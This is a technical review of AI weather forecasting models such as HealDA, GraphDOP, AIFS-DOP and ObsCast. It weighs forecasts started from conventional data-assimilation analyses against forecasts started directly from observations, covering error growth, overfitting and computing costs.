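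A serious problem with these scores is that Ni and colleagues checked each system against its own analysis. Huracan's analysis is the average of 48 estimates, so it contains less fine detail for a forecast to get wrong. *HealDA* shows how much the choice of reference can change a score. One day ahead, the CRPS of ENS for temperature near the ground was 0.41 °C against ERA5 but 0.30 °C against ECMWF's own analysis. That 27% difference is much larger than the 2% margin within which Ni and colleagues count two forecasts as equal. The test also puts Huracan at a disadvantage in one way, because ECMWF's analyses include observations from after their nominal time and Huracan's do not.

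Both systems can run without a weather centre's analysis, but they needed one for training. The networks learned to produce starting states that match ERA5, so they could also learn its biases. Aardvark's station forecasts are a partial exception, because their decoder learned from station readings.

### How errors in the starting state limit a forecast

A poor forecast from Aardvark or Huracan could come from the starting state or the forecast model. To separate the two, the HealDA team, from NVIDIA, NOAA and the research organisation MITRE, trained a network only to estimate the state of the atmosphere. They then ran existing AI forecast models, without retraining them, from both its estimates and ERA5, so any difference between the two sets of forecasts has to come from the starting state.

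HealDA uses about 10 million measurements from a 24-hour window that ends three hours after the analysis time. They come from microwave sounders, radio occultation, balloons, aircraft, buoys and other surface instruments, and satellite-derived winds. HealDA doesn't use a background forecast. The team trained it to reproduce ERA5 on a 1° grid and tested it on data from 2022.

The paper starts from a standard approximation for the growth of forecast errors:

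E(t) ≈ E(0) × e^((λ + δλ)t)

E(0) is the error of the starting state, and E(t) is the error after t days. The growth rate λ comes from atmospheric chaos, and δλ is the extra growth that an imperfect forecast model causes. Without that extra growth, errors roughly double every day. Doubling the starting error would therefore shorten the lead time by about a day, and a better forecast model could not restore that day once δλ was close to zero.

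HealDA's estimates of 500 hPa height differed from ERA5 by about twice as much as the HRES analyses did. For wind and temperature at upper levels, its differences were 50% to 100% larger than those of HRES. This comparison probably makes HRES look more accurate than it is, because HRES uses much of the same data and software as ERA5 and may share its errors. But HealDA was trained to match ERA5, so one might have expected it to come closer than HRES.

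FourCastNet3 lost up to 12 to 18 hours of lead time when the team started it from HealDA's estimates instead of ERA5. If errors double every day, that corresponds to a starting error 1.4 to 1.7 times as large. The loss was about 12 hours for Microsoft's Aurora and 18 to 24 hours for a third model, FengWu. In each case, errors grew at nearly the same rate from both starting points, so almost all the loss came from the larger initial error rather than from the models handling unfamiliar input poorly.

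The height of the 500 hPa level illustrates the size of this handicap:

| Root-mean-square error of 500 hPa height, against ERA5 | At the start | After 1 day | After 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aardvark, 2018 | 6.3 m | 9.5 m | 46 m |
| HealDA with FourCastNet3, 2022 | 4.8 m | 6.9 m | 33 m |
| ENS, 2022 | 2.7 m | 4.8 m | 29 m |

HealDA starts with as much error as ENS has after one day. Aardvark's figures are less comparable because they are for single forecasts, in a different year and on a coarser grid, while the other two rows are for ensemble averages. The HealDA team also had to read Aardvark's values off published graphs.

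The main cause of HealDA's starting error is overfitting. Over distances of 1,000 km or more, its estimates were much closer to ERA5 for 2021, a training year, than for 2022. Twenty years of data contain only 7,300 days. A forecast model can learn more from each day because the weather in one place over the next six hours depends mainly on current conditions within about 1,000 km. If each 1,000 km by 1,000 km area counts as a separate example, one global map contains about 500. Estimating the whole atmosphere from scattered measurements is a more global task, so a large network can memorise the few thousand large-scale patterns in its training data.

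Adding a background forecast improved HealDA's starting state by only about 10%, although it should make this task easier because the network only has to correct an estimate that is already roughly right. Huracan has a background and still overfits, as its forecasts for 2017, a training year, were far better than those for 2024. The HealDA team thinks more training data would help most, but the satellite record cannot be extended backwards. One option is to train on simulated weather. Another AI model of the atmosphere overfitted clearly with 10 years of simulated data and much less with 100.

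### WeatherMesh-6

WindBorne reports much better results for WeatherMesh-6, its commercial model. The model works on a 0.25° grid and uses 11 kinds of observation, including microwave and infrared satellite measurements and data from the company's own weather balloons. From July 2025 to March 2026, the error of its ensemble average was up to 38% lower than that of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and up to 32% lower than that of AIFS ENS. WeatherMesh-6 has 128 members and the ECMWF ensembles have 51 each, but for a well-calibrated ensemble this difference in size would lower the error of the average by less than 1%.

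The most striking result was for temperature near the ground, where a WeatherMesh-6 forecast four and a half days ahead was as accurate as ECMWF's physics-based forecast one day ahead. Some or all of this three-and-a-half-day lead could come from smaller local biases rather than better predictions of how weather systems move. Suppose a physics-based forecast has an error of 2 °C after one day, mostly because it is always too warm in some places and too cold in others. A model without those biases might start with an error of 1 °C and take several days to reach 2 °C, even if its errors in the positions of fronts and storms grew just as quickly.

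WeatherMesh-6 also depends more on the usual forecasting process than Aardvark or HealDA does. It corrects a background forecast, and its input from WindBorne's balloons is the difference between each measurement and that forecast. The company does not say whether the background comes from its own model or a weather centre's. The training targets of the WeatherMesh-6 family include ERA5, regional analyses and direct observations. The results are therefore good evidence that a network can assimilate data quickly and well, but weaker evidence that forecasters could do without physics-based data.

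### GraphDOP and AIFS-DOP

ECMWF is working on direct observation prediction in a project called AI-DOP. *GraphDOP* (2024) presents the project's first detailed results. In training, the network receives all the observations from a 12-hour period and predicts those of the next 12 hours. It learns only from the differences between predicted and actual measurements, with no reanalysis as input or target.

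GraphDOP's encoder connects each observation to the nearest of 40,320 points on a grid with spacing of about 1°, where the network stores 1,024 features per point. A processor moves these features forward in time. The decoder predicts a measurement by combining the features from the three nearest points. Besides these features, it needs only the place, the time and the kind of measurement, so it can predict what a balloon would measure over the Pacific even if nobody launches one there. ECMWF gets an ordinary weather map by predicting the same measurement at every point of a grid.

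GraphDOP's observations include some that data assimilation cannot yet use fully, such as visible light and many measurements affected by cloud. Its developers trained the model on data from 2004 to 2021 and validated it on data from 2022. They left out cloud-tracked winds because these usually depend on a physics-based forecast. However, GraphDOP is not fully independent of ERA5, which the developers used to find and remove gross errors in some conventional observations.

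In *AI-DOP*, Boucher, Alexe and colleagues (2026) compared a newer version with ECMWF's physics-based forecasts for June 2022. They put both on the same grid and checked them against direct measurements, which avoids the dispute over whose analysis to use as the reference.

| Outside the tropics in the northern hemisphere | Result for GraphDOP |
|---|---|
| Temperature 2 m above the ground | Starts with an error of 1.8 °C, against 2.4 °C for the physics-based model; ahead until day 4 |
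| Wind 10 m above the ground | Lower error up to day 10 |
| Temperature, wind and pressure patterns higher up | Similar for the first 24 to 36 hours, then behind |

A statistical correction of the physics-based forecasts would probably have narrowed GraphDOP's lead near the surface, as with WeatherNext 3's station head. Training GraphDOP to minimize squared error blurs its forecasts, which may explain some of its lead in wind on day 10. The test also covered only one summer month, and the errors were higher in winter.

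ECMWF's newer model, AIFS-DOP, is a version of the network behind its operational AI forecasts. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a prototype that makes live forecasts every day. Every ten minutes, ECMWF's processing system passes on newly arrived observations, and software converts them to the gridded format the model requires.

To start a forecast, the model steps through the latest 30 hours of observations in five six-hour windows. For a forecast starting at 12 UTC, the first window runs from 06 to 12 UTC on the previous day and the last from 06 to 12 UTC on the same day. The encoder turns the observations into internal features, and the processor calculates how the state of the atmosphere changes. After the fifth window, the model has a starting state from which it forecasts without new observations. A decoder turns the features into predicted measurements on a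 grid.

The windows probably serve some of the same purpose as a background forecast. A balloon launched over Canada yesterday can still affect the starting state, even if the model has no newer measurement from there. GraphDOP takes 12 hours of input, so it would no longer have that balloon's data.

AIFS-DOP uses data from microwave and infrared sounders, radio occultation, radar measurements of sea wind, weather stations, ships, buoys, balloons and aircraft. Unlike WeatherNext 3, it receives microwave soundings but no geostationary images. It also receives wind estimates made by tracking clouds, so a physics model may still influence its input. ECMWF runs one version with a grid spacing of about 100 km and another with about 30 km.

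ECMWF also used AIFS-DOP to reconstruct the weather from 1981 to 2022 in one working day, producing about 61,000 states, one every six hours, on a grid of about 112 km. According to Meteorological Technology International's *Machine learning opens new possibilities for global atmospheric reanalysis*, upper-level winds were nearly as close to independent observations as those of ERA5 at the same resolution. The reconstruction also reproduced storm tracks and the warming of the lower atmosphere. But it made dry regions such as the poles and the stratosphere too humid, Hurricane Irma too weak, and small-scale motion too low in energy. These faults would affect a forecast started from such a state.

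### A regional model that makes its own analysis

ObsCast, another Microsoft model, shows that an analysis can be made without a physics model. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (Zhao, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes its two networks. The first estimates current conditions from geostationary satellite images, radar and weather stations. It learned only from places with stations and fills in the rest of a 0.05° grid. The second predicts these grids up to 18 hours ahead.

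ObsCast therefore falls between the two designs, because it trains its forecast model on complete grids, as Huracan does, but learns from measurements instead of a reanalysis, as GraphDOP does. In daily use, only the forecast network runs, and it takes in six hours of observations directly. Besides images, radar and stations, it receives balloon measurements and data from polar-orbiting satellites over a larger area.

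At American stations excluded from training, ObsCast's analysis had a 5.9% lower temperature error than RTMA, a detailed analysis by the US weather service. The error was 2.9% lower for dew point and 17.5% lower for wind speed. Aardvark, Huracan and HealDA would be unlikely to show a similar result, because they are trained to copy ERA5, which doesn't reward them for being more accurate than ERA5.

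ObsCast also had lower errors than HRES, GFS and HRRR, the 3 km US model, for most near-surface variables up to 18 hours ahead. Its rain forecasts were clearly better for the first four to eight hours. After 14 hours, however, HRRR predicted temperature slightly better at the stations. ObsCast's errors also grew quickly along the Canadian border, because it has no forecast for the air about to enter from outside its region. The United States and Europe, where ObsCast was tested, have unusually many stations and radars. The same method would have much less data to learn from over central Africa or the Southern Ocean.

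The models differ in how much they still depend on existing forecasting systems:

| Model | Use of reanalysis in training | Gridded data needed to start a live forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Aardvark Weather | ERA5 as target | None |
| Huracan | ERA5 as target | Its own previous forecast; ERA5 once, at the beginning |
| HealDA | ERA5 as target | None |
| WeatherMesh-6 | ERA5 among the targets | A background forecast |
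| GraphDOP | ERA5 only to remove faulty readings | None |
| AIFS-DOP | None | None |
| ObsCast | None | None |

### The case for keeping the analysis

The best argument for starting from the analysis is that it makes forecasts more accurate after several days. HealDA loses 12 to 24 hours of lead time, depending on the variable and the forecast model. At the traditional rate of progress, one day per decade, that would undo five to ten years of improvement. GraphDOP doesn't lose lead time in the first day or so, but it then falls behind on upper-level winds and pressure patterns, which steer the weather near the ground. A forecast for next week depends more on these patterns than on getting today's temperature right at each station.

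The analysis also contains variables that nobody measures directly over most of the globe. A balloon measures the wind at an altitude of 12 km, but balloons are rare over the oceans. Data assimilation fills the gaps with physical laws, while a network has to learn the relationships from examples. Peter Lean, in *Field campaign data in observation-driven AI weather prediction*, describes how ECMWF checks whether its networks have done so. Away from the equator and the ground, wind and pressure are nearly in balance, which gives

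f ≈ (v × ∂Φ/∂x − u × ∂Φ/∂y) / (u² + v²)

Here u and v are the eastward and northward wind, and Φ is the height of a pressure level multiplied by gravity. The Coriolis parameter f describes the effect of the Earth's rotation and depends only on latitude. At 45° north, f is about 0.0001 per second, so in a west wind of 20 m/s the 500 hPa level should fall by about 210 m over 1,000 km towards the north. If the model's wind and height give a very different f, they are inconsistent with each other.

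Meteorological Technology International reports that AIFS-DOP passed checks of this kind. In *Learning from nature* (2025), ECMWF researchers also found that GraphDOP had formed a single internal description of the atmosphere, shared by different types of observation. So a network can infer a good deal about what has not been measured. This is harder for places and quantities with few measurements of any kind, because there is little data to correct errors during training. The excess humidity in the stratosphere may be one example. HealDA and Huracan were both weakest on 500 hPa height, which they had to infer mostly from temperature and other measurements.

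Changes in instruments also cause difficulty for these models. In the data for HealDA's test year, some microwave sounders were missing for a month or more. Errors rose by about 5% to 10% for most variables and varied more for 500 hPa height. That is a fairly small loss for a model without a background forecast, but data assimilation would have carried information forward from before the gap. New satellites are harder still, because a network may have no past measurements from them to learn from, whereas an assimilation system can calculate the radiation that a new instrument should record.

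The HealDA team argues that it is also easier to add a new instrument to a network than to a conventional system, which requires a lot of manual work on error estimates and quality control. HealDA would need only a small additional encoder and some further training, and perhaps no changes if the new instrument resembles an old one. None of these studies tested this on a newly launched satellite. GraphDOP's developers randomly hide a quarter of the satellite data and half of the conventional data during training to prevent overfitting. This should also help the network cope with missing data.

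### The case for dropping it

A model that learns from the analysis also learns its errors, such as ERA5's excess rain, and cannot start a forecast until the analysis is ready. Boucher and colleagues argue that data assimilation leaves some of the value of satellite measurements unused, because it relies on simplified calculations of radiation and cannot describe all the uncertainties. If so, a better forecast model will not recover the information the analysis leaves out. ECMWF slides from April 2026 cite an estimate that better starting states could extend forecasts by four to five days, while better models could add only one or two.

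That estimate describes what much better starting states would make possible, not what AI-DOP is expected to achieve. Current networks mostly produce worse starting states than data assimilation does. But the estimate explains why ECMWF pursues the idea while its own analyses are still better. Small improvements in the starting state help more than similar improvements in a forecast model that is already close to the limit.

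The gain in speed is easier to demonstrate. ECMWF's prototype can produce a forecast within minutes of the latest observations arriving, and ECMWF sees no basic obstacle to hourly or half-hourly updates. WindBorne's forecasts are ready 30 to 40 minutes after each run's observation cutoff. HealDA would be slower in practice because it uses measurements taken up to three hours after the time of its analysis.

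The networks also need less computing. According to *HealDA*, data assimilation takes about 40% of the computing in ECMWF's operational forecasts. The ensemble of analyses used to start ENS takes about an hour on roughly 1,800 computers. HealDA produces its analysis in less than a second on one graphics processor, and FourCastNet3 produces a ten-day forecast in less than a minute. However, ECMWF's main analysis has a grid spacing of 9 km and 137 levels, compared with about 100 km and 13 levels for HealDA, so it contains more than a thousand times as many values. HealDA also needed ERA5 for training, and its figures do not include the computing used to make ERA5.

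A company or small weather service may save less than expected by doing without ECMWF's analysis, because ECMWF has to produce it anyway for its own forecasts and other users pay only for the data. ECMWF would save the most, but only if it stopped running data assimilation altogether, which would also end the supply of analyses to WeatherNext 3 and everyone else who starts from them.

Independence from weather centres is a better reason for others to try this approach. Most leading AI models start from the analyses of a few weather centres, so a fault or a change of access at one centre can affect all of them. Zhao and colleagues argue that regional organisations could build and improve detailed forecasts from local observations without running a physics model. This could help a country that has a good radar and station network but no supercomputer.

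But observations also come from a few large institutions. Space agencies own the satellites, and Modigliani and colleagues emphasise that ECMWF collects and checks data on a scale a single national service could not easily match. The AIFS-DOP prototype depends on the same processing system that supplies 4D-Var. A forecaster who stopped using ECMWF's analysis would still need someone to collect soundings from dozens of satellites within an hour or two and notice when an instrument fails.

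### The case for combining them

A less accurate source can still improve a more accurate one, as in the thermometer example of data assimilation. Suppose the analysis has an error of 1 unit and a network's estimate has an error of 2. If the errors are independent, the best weights are 4 to 1 in favor of the analysis, and the combined error is about 0.89, or 11% lower than that of the analysis alone. If errors double every day, this improvement adds about four hours of lead time.

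The independence condition matters here because HealDA uses many of the same observations as ERA5 and was trained to reproduce it, so the two will often be wrong in the same way. GraphDOP or AIFS-DOP could be more useful to combine with an analysis, even if they are no more accurate than HealDA, because they were trained directly on measurements. Observations made after the analysis cutoff would also help.

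WeatherNext 3 does something similar inside one network, without fixed weights. In slides from April 2025, ECMWF also presented combining its AI model with observations as the alternative if AI-DOP fell short, and said that such hybrids were already showing promise. Boucher and colleagues say that AI models could use observations alongside reanalysis, in place of parts of data assimilation, or on their own.

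A combined model can still inherit biases from the analysis, and its developers have to adapt it when the physics model changes. It also doesn't reduce the computing needed for data assimilation. For now, these disadvantages are smaller than losing half a day or more of lead time by starting from observations alone. They would matter more if a network that had never learned from a reanalysis could forecast several days ahead as accurately as a model that starts from ECMWF's analyses, with both checked against the same balloons and weather stations.
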